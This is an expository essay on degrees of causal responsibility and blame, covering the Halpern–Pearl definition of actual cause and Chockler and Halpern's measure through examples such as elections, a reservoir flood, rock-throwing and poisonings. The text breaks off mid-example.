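# Degrees of responsibility and blame for outcomes with several causes over time

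## Contributing causes, and how causal models represent them

Graded measures of responsibility use numbers to express how much of an outcome is due to each of its causes, for example when a few acts and some luck together produce one harm. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern start from how many other things would have had to be different before a given act decided the outcome. Measures that borrow from cooperative game theory instead divide the outcome into shares that add up to the whole. Both approaches require working out what would have happened without some of the acts or the luck, which takes a model of how the causes combine to produce the outcome.

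These numbers measure causal responsibility, which is the part an event played in bringing about an outcome. Moral responsibility also depends on what the agent intended, what she knew and what else she could have done. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternatives. Their example is President Truman, who was clearly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his decision was morally reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and where it would have led. They illustrate the role of knowledge with a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor did not know that the drug could harm people with high blood pressure, he perhaps deserves no blame, though a court may care more about what he ought to have known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, causing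 a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being legally responsible for it, and people are often held liable for harm that somebody else caused.

### Variables, equations and interventions

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year" is about particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the second kind of causation actual causality. Who or what flooded a town is also a question of actual causality. People ask such questions after the fact, knowing what happened, but they still need general knowledge to answer them. A structural causal model is a way to write that knowledge down.

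A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that fixes its value in terms of the others. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) builds one for a forest fire that lightning or an arsonist's match may start. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. MD represents the dropped match in the same way, and FF the forest fire. If either source is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the right-hand side fixes the left and never the reverse. If a volcano sets the forest on fire, the value of MD does not change.

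Exogenous variables represent background facts settled outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, which determine whether lightning strikes and whether he drops his match. A particular setting of these variables is the *context*. The other variables are endogenous, and their values follow from the equations. Most of the literature uses models without loops, in which solving the equations in order from a given context yields exactly one set of values.

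The equations are deterministic, even though the theory is supposed to cover luck. Lightning, for example, does not always start a fire. One could write that it does so with probability 0.8, but Halpern thinks it much simpler to assume that further facts, such as how dry the wood is and how much undergrowth there is, determine whether a fire starts, and to put those facts into the context. Uncertainty about them then becomes a probability over contexts.

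To find out what would have happened if something had been different, one intervenes on the model by replacing the equation for a variable with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations alone. Suppose that lightning struck and the arsonist dropped his match, and either alone was enough to start the fire. Setting MD to 0 gives FF = max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest would have burned without him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Pearl describes the operation as surgical because it cuts a variable off from whatever normally determines it. Only variables downstream of the intervention can change, so taking away the match has no effect on the arsonist's motives.

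This may seem circular, since the equations already contain causal information. Halpern and Pearl, whose paper *Causes and Explanations* is the source of the definition of actual cause given below, answer that they never set out to reduce causation to something non-causal. The equations hold generic knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses it to determine what caused a particular fire. Their answer seems fair, though limited.

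The choice of variables matters more, because only endogenous variables can be causes. If a model omits oxygen or treats it as part of the context, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire, though someone who studies fires on Mount Everest might well want it to be one. Lawyers distinguish causes from mere conditions, and Halpern suggests exogenous variables as one way to represent conditions. Two people can therefore accept the same definition of causation and still disagree about what caused the harm if they choose different variables. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a merit because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the world, which is what people argue about in court anyway. But a modeller who treats the weather as part of the context has also decided, before measuring anything, that the weather bears no responsibility.

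### The but-for test and three ways in which causes combine

An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is the oldest test for an actual cause. David Hume included the idea in a definition of cause in 1748, and Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. To apply the test in a model, one intervenes on that event alone and checks whether the outcome changes. An act that passes is called *critical*.

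Chockler and Halpern apply the but-for test to an election between Mr. B and Mr. G with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is critical, since a single switched vote would have given Mr. G the victory. If Mr. B wins 11–0, switching any one vote makes the result 10–1, and he still wins. By the test, then, no individual vote was a cause of his victory. Chockler and Halpern concede that people sometimes describe the cause of such a landslide as diffuse.

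Whether the but-for test correctly identifies causes depends on how they combine. Under *joint necessity*, the outcome required every one of the causes. Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who drop matches in different parts of a forest, where either match alone would have died out. The forest would not have burned if either man had kept his match, so the test correctly identifies both as causes.

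*Overdetermination* means that more causes were present and operating than the outcome needed. Make the same forest so dry that either match would have burned all of it, and let both fires burn. Neither match is now critical, and the test clears both arsonists. The 11–0 vote has the same structure, with five votes to spare. (Whether the surplus ought to lessen anybody's moral responsibility is a further dispute.)

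In *pre-emption*, one cause brings about the outcome before a second sufficient cause can take effect. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she had not thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, yet almost everyone would agree that she broke the bottle.

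Pre-emption is a stronger objection to the test than overdetermination is, because people have clear judgements about Suzy's case. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work in the 1970s made counterfactual theories of causation popular, thought that symmetrical overdetermination was a poor test case for any theory because people have no clear judgements about it.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but change the circumstances in which they apply it. The forest fire does not depend on the first arsonist in the actual circumstances, but it would if the second arsonist had dropped no match. A *contingency* is a supposed setting of other variables under which one tests whether the outcome depends on an act. Deciding which contingencies to allow is difficult, because a sufficiently contrived one could make almost anything look like a cause.

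Take an act X = x and an outcome φ, both of which really happened. Divide the endogenous variables into a group Z, which holds X and the variables on the path from X to the outcome, and a group W, which holds everything off to the side. The act is an *actual cause* of φ if there is some alternative x′ to the act, and some setting w′ of W, such that:

1. The outcome depends on the act under the contingency. With X at x′ and W at w′, the outcome does not occur: $[X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w']\,\neg\varphi$.
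2. The act still suffices under the contingency. With X at its actual value x, the outcome occurs even if one applies only some part W′ of the contingency, and even if one holds any part Z′ of the path at its actual values z*: $[X \leftarrow x, W' \leftarrow w', Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi$.
3. The cause is minimal. No smaller part of it meets the conditions. Otherwise "dropped a match and sneezed" would count as a cause of the fire.

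(In the papers the requirement that act and outcome both happened is condition AC1, dependence and sufficiency together make up AC2, and minimality is AC3.)

In the landslide, suppose five of the other ten voters had chosen Mr. G. The first voter would then decide a 6–5 election. Mr. B would lose if she switched, and he would win if she stayed with him, even if some of the five went back to their real votes. She is therefore an actual cause of his win, and by the same argument, so is each of the other ten voters.

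The example of Suzy and Billy shows why the second condition is needed. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle represents both throws in the same way, so both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits and one for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, which happens only if he throws and hers does not hit. Suzy's throw meets both conditions under the contingency that Billy does not throw. Under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, the bottle depends on Billy's throw, so his throw meets the first condition. But his rock never actually hit the bottle, and if one holds that fact fixed, his throw no longer suffices to break it, so it fails the second condition and is not a cause.

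This is the answer we want, but the derivation is a little strange because it relies on a situation in which Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and his perfectly aimed rock misses. Chockler and Halpern note that one may not want to allow a setting that contradicts the story's description of his aim.

The definition has three versions, which differ in the contingencies they permit. The original version, from 2001, had a weaker second condition that applied the contingency only as a whole. It gives the wrong result when A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own gun, killing a prisoner. Under the contingency that B shoots and C does not, the death depends on A's loading B's gun, so the original version counts A as a cause even though C's gun killed the prisoner. The updated version, from 2005, is the one set out above. It excludes A because restoring only B's actual failure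 to shoot leaves the prisoner alive.

The third version, from Halpern's 2015 paper, is simpler and stricter. It allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values, and sufficiency then follows automatically. As Halpern and Pass (2025) put it in *Causality Without Causal Models*, A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on some true fact. For example, Suzy's throw is a but-for cause given that Billy's rock did not hit.

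The stricter rule changes the verdict in cases of overdetermination. We can no longer suppose that the second arsonist dropped no match, since he did drop one. The two matches together are therefore the cause of the fire, and each is only *part* of a cause. Likewise, in the 11–0 vote, any six voters together form a cause, because at least six votes would have had to switch to defeat Mr. B. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts, so the difference may matter less than it first appears. The stricter rule gives a better result in an example he reports from Jonathan Livengood, in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate is added for whom nobody votes, both older versions count the two people who voted for B as causes of A's victory, but the 2015 version does not.

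All three versions agree wherever there is a but-for cause, and all three fail on some cases. In one, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. Every version makes the bodyguard a cause of the victim's survival, even though the victim would never have been in danger without him. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing series of proposals and counterexamples, calls the Halpern–Pearl account the most influential, and notes that some authors have given up looking for a single definition. Chockler and Halpern based their degree of responsibility on the 2001 version, under which each of the eleven voters is a separate cause.

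### The reservoir

Suppose Agent A releases one unit of water into a reservoir on Monday and another on Tuesday. Agent B releases one unit on Wednesday, and rain happens to add one more on Thursday. The town below floods if the reservoir holds three or more units on Friday, and in this case it does flood.

Let A₁ and A₂ stand for A's two releases, B for the release by agent B, R for the rain and F for the flood. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The reservoir starts empty and loses nothing before Friday, so the equation for the flood is:

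F = 1 if A₁ + A₂ + B + R ≥ 3, and F = 0 otherwise.

The context sets each of the four inputs to 1 separately, so neither agent reacts to what the other does, and A's release on Tuesday does not depend on her release on Monday. The rain has its own variable, so it can be a cause alongside the three releases.

The flood depends on the reservoir's level on Friday, when it holds four units, one more than the flood needed. Three units were already there by Wednesday night, but the rain still came in time to count toward Friday's level, unlike Billy's rock, which came too late to matter. The flood is therefore overdetermined.

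## Degree of responsibility: how many changes make an act critical

By the original Halpern–Pearl definition, all four events at the reservoir caused the flood, and all eleven voters caused Mr. B's 11–0 victory. If he had won 6–5, each of his six voters would also have been a cause. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish the close election, in which each of those six votes was decisive, from the landslide, which had five votes to spare. Chockler and Halpern wanted a number that separates the two cases, and they based it on the contingency that the definition already uses, which is the change to the actual situation that makes an act critical. The smaller that change is, the closer the act came to deciding the outcome and the more it mattered.

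### The definition and the two elections

The *degree of responsibility* of an act X = x for an outcome φ is:

- 0 if the act is not an actual cause of the outcome;
- 1/(k + 1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of other variables that must differ from their actual values before the outcome depends on the act.

The contingency must meet both the dependence and sufficiency conditions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, so not every set of changes qualifies. An act that is already critical needs no changes, so k = 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. Every other cause has a degree strictly between 0 and 1. A contingency may also hold some variables at their actual values, which doesn't count as a change and so doesn't add to k. This rule makes no difference in the elections, but it determines Suzy's degree of responsibility in the rock-throwing case.

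In the 6–5 election, each of Mr. B's six voters is critical and has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, the first voter becomes critical once five others have switched. If only four had switched, Mr. B would lead 7–4 and would still win 6–5 if she switched too. The smallest number of changes needed is therefore five, so she and every other voter have degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter would have degree 1/501. People who voted for the loser have degree 0 because their votes did not cause the victory.

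### Identical contributions and a threshold

Both elections follow a simple general rule. Suppose that n identical contributions are present and that the outcome occurs whenever at least q are. Any one contribution is critical if exactly q − 1 of the others are present, since the total is then q with it and q − 1 without it. There are n − 1 others, so (n − 1) − (q − 1) = n − q of them have to go. If fewer go, at least q others remain and the outcome occurs anyway. The sufficiency condition causes no trouble, because undoing some of the removals only raises the total. Each contribution therefore has degree

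$$\frac{1}{n-q+1}$$

The quantity n − q is the surplus, and the degree depends on nothing else. (A lone voter who elects Mr. B 1–0 scores 1, and so does each of his hundred voters in a 100–99 election.)

| Case | Present (n) | Needed (q) | Degree of each | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matches, either enough | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two matches, both needed | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6–5 vote | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
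| 11–0 vote | 11 | 6 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Reservoir | 4 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 |

The reservoir holds one unit more than the flood requires, so A's release on Monday is not critical as things stand. Without the rain, the reservoir would hold three units with Monday's release and two without it, so the flood would depend on the release. One change is enough to make the release critical, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. Removing Tuesday's or Wednesday's unit instead of the rain would have the same effect.

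By the same argument, A's release on Tuesday, B's release and the rain each get 1/2. The measure applies to acts and weather in the same way, as long as both have a variable in the model. The order of the four events doesn't matter, because the equation only adds up the water. If Thursday had been dry, the three releases would each have had degree 1, so the rain halved the degree of responsibility for releases that had already happened.

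The last column of the table gives the sum of the degrees, n/(n − q + 1), which is 1 when a single contribution would have been enough and more than 1 in every other case of this kind. The degrees are therefore not shares of the outcome. If the flood did a million dollars' worth of damage, charging each event its degree times that amount would raise two million. Halpern notes that the degree lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability. For the same reason, adding the scores of Agent A's two releases does not give a score for Agent A.

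The degree of responsibility can naturally be read as a measure of how much a system can lose before it fails. Chockler and Halpern use it this way to check computer programs. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) gives the example of a system that must eventually grant every request, and in which three grants follow a single request. No grant is critical, since the other two would satisfy the requirement. Each has degree 1/3, which means that the system would still work if any two of the three failed. An engineer who wants a robust system will try to keep every component's degree low. If a great many states have a low degree, either the system contains redundant states or the engineer left out part of the specification.

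Computing the degree of responsibility under a threshold rule only requires counting, but the general problem is hard. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman show in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* that for models with two-valued variables it is complete for the class FP<sup>NP[log n]</sup> (polynomial time plus a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for NP problems). Chockler and Halpern show that models with more values need a solver one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) proves that the complexity changes again under the 2005 version of the definition of cause. For practical purposes, it may be enough to know that Chockler considers the full computation intractable for all but very small systems, but manageable if one looks only for causes above a chosen degree.

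### Suzy, Billy and a throw that could not have missed

In cases of pre-emption, the score depends on how detailed the model is. The coarse model of the rock-throwing case, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, has the same structure as the case of two matches where either is enough to start the fire. Suzy's throw becomes critical if Billy does not throw, so her score is 1/2, and Billy's is 1/2 for the same reason.

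In the finer model, which also records whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. His throw is no longer an actual cause because it fails the sufficiency condition when we restore the fact that his rock did not hit.

Suzy's score rises to 1 when Chockler and Halpern hold two variables at their actual values, so that Billy throws and his rock does not hit the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she does not, because Billy's rock still cannot hit it. Her throw is therefore critical without any changes to the actual values, so k is 0.

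The problem is again that Billy's perfectly aimed rock has to miss an intact bottle. Chockler and Halpern therefore consider a refinement in which the modeller lists the allowable settings. If the modeller excludes this one, Suzy is critical only if Billy does not throw. That is one change, so her score goes back to 1/2.

They say that the restriction seems to capture a significant intuition. Halpern built a similar restriction into the definition in 2014, by requiring that the situation under the contingency be at least as normal as what really happened. (Readers who go to the 2004 paper will find that its introduction gives Suzy 1/2 without qualification and its discussion gives her 1 or 1/2. The worked example in the body of the paper, followed here, explains both figures.)

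The repair is somewhat awkward because it bars the setting that reduced Billy's score to 0, in which only Billy throws and his rock fails to hit. Billy keeps his 0 only because the restriction applies to the act and the contingency, not to the actual values that one restores when testing sufficiency. A modeller who excluded impossible settings everywhere could no longer use this argument to show that Billy did not break the bottle.

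With the restriction in place, the scores are 1/2 for Suzy and 0 for Billy, which add up to less than 1. Chockler and Halpern explain that Suzy is only half responsible, even though nobody else broke the bottle, because the degree partly measures whether there were other potential causes, and Billy's throw was one. On that reading, Suzy's score is 1/2 because the bottle would have broken even without her throw. They also suspect that a court would hold Billy partly responsible despite his score of 0.

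### A dam that breaks when the third unit arrives

The reservoir example has the same structure as the rock-throwing case if the dam breaks as soon as the third unit of water arrives, whatever the level on Friday. The same four units arrive on the same four days, so the dam breaks on Wednesday, and the town is already flooded when it rains on Thursday.

The model now needs a variable for each day on which the dam might break:

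- Early = 1 if A₁ + A₂ + B ≥ 3, meaning that the dam breaks on Wednesday.
- Late = 1 if Early = 0 and A₁ + A₂ + B + R ≥ 3, meaning that the dam survives Wednesday and breaks on Thursday.
- F = max(Early, Late).

If A had not released any water on Monday, the reservoir would have held two units on Wednesday night, the rain would have added the third, and the flood would have depended on the rain. But the dam did not actually break on Thursday, and when Late is set to 0 to reflect this, the town stays dry whether or not it rains. The rain therefore fails the sufficiency condition for causation. It also fails under every other contingency, because it can affect the town only by causing a break on Thursday, so its score drops from 1/2 to 0.

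The three releases are in Suzy's position. If we hold Late at its actual value of 0 and remove Monday's release, the dam does not break on Wednesday, because it contains only two units, or on Thursday, because Late is fixed at 0. The release is therefore critical with no changes and gets degree 1. However, this requires the dam to withstand a third unit on Thursday, which contradicts the story. If we rule out that setting, we have to suppose instead that it did not rain, and each release gets degree 1/2.

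So the rain has either the same score as A's and B's releases or no score at all, depending on when the dam would give way, even though the amounts of water and the dates stay the same. The formula for the degree does not refer to time, so order affects the score only if the modeller adds variables that record it. Chockler makes the same observation about computer systems, where a model needs auxiliary variables for the order of the grants to represent the idea that the first grant is important and the later ones are not.

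### The version for Halpern's stricter definition

Under Halpern's 2015 definition of cause, which never changes the values of other variables, k would always be 0 and every cause would score 1. In his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Halpern therefore counts differently. An act that is part of no cause gets 0. Otherwise its degree is

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of variables in the cause}+\text{number of variables held fixed}}$$

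for whichever cause containing the act makes the total smallest.

When the contributions are identical, the scores do not change. In the 11–0 vote, any six voters together form a cause, with nothing held fixed, so each gets 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, each majority voter is a cause by herself and gets 1. More generally, preventing the outcome requires removing n − q + 1 contributions, which leaves q − 1. The smallest joint cause therefore has n − q + 1 members, and each member's score is 1/(n − q + 1), as in the old formula. At the reservoir, if the flood again depends on Friday's level, any two of the four events form a cause because only two units would remain without them, so each event still gets 1/2.

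Suzy's score in the finer model does change, from 1 under the 2004 measure to 1/2. Her throw is a cause by itself if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, and one variable in the cause plus one held fixed gives 1/2. In the coarse model the two throws together are the cause, which also gives 1/2. Her score is now the same in both models, and we don't have to declare any setting impossible to get this result. It is better not to bar the setting in which Billy's rock misses, because Suzy's throw would then no longer be a cause by itself, the two throws would form a joint cause in the finer model too, and Billy would also get 1/2.

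The advantage of counting variables held fixed is clearest in a symmetrical case. Halpern takes the fire for which either lightning or a dropped match was enough and adds three variables for whether it started from the lightning only, the match only, or both. If we hold fixed that the fire did not start from the match only, there is no fire without the lightning, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself. This raises its degree from 1/2 to 1 by the 2004 measure, and the match's degree rises in the same way, although the only change is a longer description of the fire. By the later measure, both stay at 1/2.

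Chockler's 2016 survey keeps the older definition of cause but gives nearly the same remedy. It restates the degree of responsibility with k counting every variable in the smallest contingency, whether or not its value changes. The degrees in the voting examples stay the same, and Suzy's degree in the finer model is 1/2.

Scores also change when the contributions are unequal. In an example from Halpern's 2015 paper, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. Suppose it takes 80 kilograms to kill them. The larger polluter is critical and has degree 1 on either measure. The smaller polluter gets 1/2 on the 2004 measure if the larger one could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, because the smaller one's 60 would then have made the difference. It gets 0 on that measure if the larger one could only have dumped 100 kilograms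 or nothing. It gets 0 on the later measure in either case.

Halpern is unsure about the right answer. He notes that the law would typically count the smaller company as a contributing cause, and he doubts that this should depend on which amounts the other company could dump. The later measure removes this dependence, but it does so by assigning the smaller company no responsibility at all.

### The fire that went out and came back

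An agent's responsibility can depend as much on what she would otherwise have done as on what she did. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré in which a smoker throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest and starts a fire. Just as the fire is about to go out, a second man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire, whatever the smoker intended.

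On Chockler and Halpern's account, the smoker's degree of responsibility depends on what the man with the oil would have done if there had been no flames to revive. Suppose first that he would have started a fire anyway. In a simple model, the forest burns if and only if he acts, and he acts whether or not anyone has dropped a cigarette. No contingency makes the forest fire depend on the smoker, so the smoker's degree of responsibility is 0, which agrees with Hart and Honoré.

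Suppose the second man would have gone home if he had not seen the fire. Without the cigarette there would then have been no flames, no oil and no forest fire. The smoker's act and the pouring of the oil are both causes. Chockler and Halpern say the smoker's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because the outcome depends on the cigarette with nothing else changed. The second man's degree is also 1, since the fire would have gone out if he had left it alone. Perhaps they had in mind that a dying fire contributes less than a can of oil does, but their definition cannot represent that difference.

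The smoker's score of 0 also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose the second man is determined to burn the forest, but the model has separate variables for pouring oil on existing flames and for lighting a new fire. He actually lit no new fire. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the cigarette, the forest survives, so the smoker's score rises to 1 by the same argument that gave Suzy a score of 1. (Halpern's later version would give 1/2.) Deciding which model describes the case better takes some judgement, and the law would bring in further considerations. Halpern mentions that the law sometimes treats a third party's deliberate malice as an abnormal intervention, which affects who counts as a cause.

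### Unequal contributions

Counting changes ignores their size. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They say each person's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but intuitively the one who dumped 900 pounds should bear more.

The figure of 1/2 is also a mistake. The total load is 1,000 pounds, so the porch would have stood if either person had stayed away. Each load is therefore critical and has degree of responsibility 1. The complaint still holds because the two people get equal scores for very unequal loads.

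Their repair is to give each variable a weight, here the number of pounds. Find the lightest set of other variables that one has to change to make the act critical, and call it W. The weighted degree is

$$\frac{wt(X)}{wt(W)+wt(X)}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the original measure. In the porch example as described, adding weights has no effect. Either load is critical without any other change, so the weight of W is 0 and both people still get 1. The expected answer requires a porch so weak that either load alone would have broken it. The 900-pound load is then critical only if the other load is removed, so it gets 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9, and the smaller load gets 0.1. Weights make a difference only when there were more causes than were needed to produce the outcome.

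This may not be a fault. In 2014 Halpern described an election in which one person controls 8 votes, a second controls 3 and a third controls 10. The first two choose Mr. B, who beats Mr. G by 11 to 10. Mr. B needed both blocks to win, and Halpern expects many people to agree that each of the two controllers deserves a degree of responsibility of 1. The porch case has the same structure, so if the 8 votes and the 3 votes deserve the same score, it is hard to see why 900 pounds should get a higher score than 100.

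In both examples, a score of 1 means only that the outcome would have been different without the contribution. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they defined, and the porch example supports that name.

Removing the third person from Halpern's example of voting blocks reveals a different problem. The person with 8 votes decides the election alone and has degree 1. If people must cast their blocks whole, the other person's 3 votes are not a cause of the result. If people may split their blocks, the 3 votes would be decisive if the larger block split 4–4. That split changes only one variable, so the person with 3 votes has degree 1/2, and would still have degree 1/2 if the blocks had been 1,000 votes and 1.

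Halpern calls the original measure "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests several replacements. One divides 1 by 1 plus the weights of the variables that must change, which gives the holder of the 3 votes 1/9. (Chockler and Halpern's ratio would give 3/11.) Another counts the ways an act could become critical. The larger block could have voted in eight other ways, and in three of them, with 3, 4 or 5 of its votes for Mr. B, the smaller block decides the election, so the smaller block's score is 3/8. A third makes responsibility fall exponentially with the number of changes, as 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which would reduce each voter's responsibility in the 11–0 landslide from 1/6 to 1/32. Halpern does not choose among them and thinks that different applications may call for different variants.

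### What counts as one change

The problem of size stems from the problem of how to divide the world into variables. Chockler and Halpern point out that if a model of the 11–0 vote keeps a variable for the first voter but uses a single variable to list the other ten votes, the first voter's degree of responsibility becomes 1/2. Five other people still have to switch, but this counts as one change because their votes are all in the same variable.

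They say that suitable weights can deal with this. The natural weight for a block of ten voters is ten, which gives the first voter 1/(10 + 1) = 1/11. Recovering 1/6 requires a weight of five, the number of voters who would have to switch, so a modeller must first work out the answer in the more detailed model to find the suitable weight.

Dividing an event into smaller pieces causes similar trouble in the reservoir example. In the version where the level on Friday decides, suppose that Thursday's rain came as two showers of half a unit each, with a variable for each shower. Removing one shower is now enough to make Monday's release critical, since the reservoir would then hold 3.5 units with the release and 2.5 without it. That is one change, so the release still gets 1/2. Removing any one of the three releases makes a shower critical, so each shower also gets 1/2, the same score that the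 whole day's rain had before.

Weighting every variable by its volume of water lowers each shower's degree of responsibility to 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3, but it also changes the people's degrees. The contingency that makes Monday's release critical now weighs only half a unit, so the release's degree is 1/(0.5 + 1) = 2/3, up from 1/2 when the rain was a single variable. Agent A's responsibility for Monday's release has gone up because a break in the rain on Thursday afternoon divided it into separate showers.

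## One agent's earlier and later acts

An assassin puts a lethal dose of poison into a victim's water and adds a second lethal dose an hour later. Either dose would have killed the victim, so each poisoning has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, like each of the two matches in the dry forest. If the assassin had stopped after one dose, that act would have had degree 1. If he had added ten lethal doses in all, each act would have had degree 1/10.

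These numbers are defensible as scores for individual acts, since one dose in ten makes less difference than a single dose given alone. But few people would think the assassin became less responsible by giving more doses. Scoring the assassin himself requires a rule for treating several acts as one person's conduct.

### From the acts to the person

The simplest rule is to put everything a person does into one variable. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) similarly assigns responsibility to an agent's whole strategy. At the reservoir, let A be the number of units Agent A released (0, 1 or 2), so that the town floods if A + B + R ≥ 3. If she had released nothing, the reservoir would have held two units on Friday and the town would have stayed dry. Her conduct is therefore critical as things stand and has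 degree 1, although her two releases have degree 1/2 each. B's release and the rain still have degree 1/2 each.

Her score also depends on her options. If she had to release either one unit or two, the reservoir would have held at least three units whatever she chose. Her conduct would then be critical only if either B's release or the rain had not occurred, so its degree of responsibility would be 1/2.

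The degrees of responsibility for a person's separate acts do not determine the degree for her conduct as a whole. Suppose a valley floods if A opens both of her sluice gates or if B opens his one gate, and all three are open. If B's gate were closed, closing either of A's gates would prevent the flood, so opening each has degree 1/2, like each release at the reservoir. But closing both of A's gates would not prevent the flood while B's gate is open. A's conduct as a whole needs one other change before it becomes critical, so her degree is 1/2 here, whereas it is 1 at the reservoir. At the reservoir, either of her releases is enough without the other, so removing both changes the outcome although removing one does not. In the valley, her gates cause a flood only if both are open, so closing the second adds nothing to closing the first.

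Merging one person's acts into a single variable can also raise another person's degree of responsibility. Suppose more rain had brought a fifth unit to the reservoir. If each unit has its own variable, B's release becomes critical only after two other units are removed, so its degree is 1/3. If one variable covers all of A's conduct, a single change removes both of her units, and B's degree rises to 1/2.

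### Counting a person's acts within a cause

Another approach keeps a variable for each act and counts how many belong to the same person. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, introduced it to determine who is responsible when a joint project fails. They use Halpern's 2015 definition of cause and his later way of counting. An agent's degree of responsibility is 0 if none of her acts is part of a cause. Otherwise it is the largest value of

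$$\frac{m}{k}$$

over all causes and contingencies, where k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number in the contingency, and m is the number of variables in the cause that the agent controls.

In one example, two contractors are upgrading a highway. The cable contractor has to lay cables for the traffic signals. The surfacing contractor has to do a preparatory task before the cables go in and surface the road afterwards. None of the three tasks gets done. If the cable contractor was willing to work but could not start, the cause of the failure is the surfacing contractor's two omissions. Each omission has degree 1/2, so the surfacing contractor has 2/2 = 1 and the cable contractor has 0. If the cable contractor was also unwilling, the cause consists of three omissions, and the surfacing contractor has 2/3 and the cable contractor 1/3.

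At the reservoir, one of the two-event causes consists of A's two releases, so her degree is 2/2 = 1, and B's is 1/2. The assassin who adds two doses also has degree 1. In the valley, every cause contains B's gate and one of A's, so A's degree is 1/2. These results all match those obtained when a single variable represents each person.

The two approaches give different answers when the surplus is larger. With five units in the reservoir, three must be removed before the town is safe, so each cause contains three events. A controls at most two of them and has degree 2/3. Treating her conduct as a single variable gives 1/2, because that variable becomes critical after one other change. It is hard to say which number is better, since the first measures how much she did and the second measures only how close she came to deciding the outcome.

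### The poisoner who would have tried again

A's release on Tuesday does not depend on what she did on Monday, but people usually choose later acts in light of earlier ones, which makes it harder to say what caused the outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this problem in a standard model in which several agents act over a series of steps and each sees only part of the situation.

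At each step, an agent has an *information state*, which is what she knows and remembers when she chooses an act. Her policy determines which act she chooses in each information state, perhaps with some randomness. Triantafyllou and colleagues turn this into a structural causal model whose variables include both information states and acts, so one can change an act and work out how the agents would have reacted.

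In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. His policy is to poison it unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Let P₁ and P₂ be 1 if he adds poison at the first and second chance, and let D be 1 if the victim dies. The equations are P₂ = 1 − P₁ and D = max(P₁, P₂).

The first poisoning is not a but-for cause, because without it the assassin would have poisoned the water an hour later. Saving the victim requires both removing the first poisoning and keeping the assassin from poisoning the water later. By the but-for test, the cause of death therefore consists of both the poisoning at the first chance and the failure to poison at the second. That is clearly wrong, since leaving the glass alone did not help to kill anyone. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that the act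 one needs to prevent at the second chance is one the assassin would have committed if he had found the water clean, not one he actually committed.

Halpern's 2015 definition gives a better answer. If we hold fixed that the assassin added no poison at the second chance, the victim's death depends on the first poisoning alone. The later non-act is part of the contingency, not the cause. The same argument made Suzy's throw a cause, but it is less strained here because an assassin can easily choose not to poison a glass.

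### The bodyguard whose antidote the assassin sees

Holding later acts fixed gives a worse result when someone chooses the later act to defeat the earlier one. In the second example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard expects an attack and can put an antidote in either the victim's water or his wine. The antidote works only on poison in the same drink. The bodyguard chooses the water. The assassin sees this, as he would have seen any other choice, and kills the victim by poisoning the wine.

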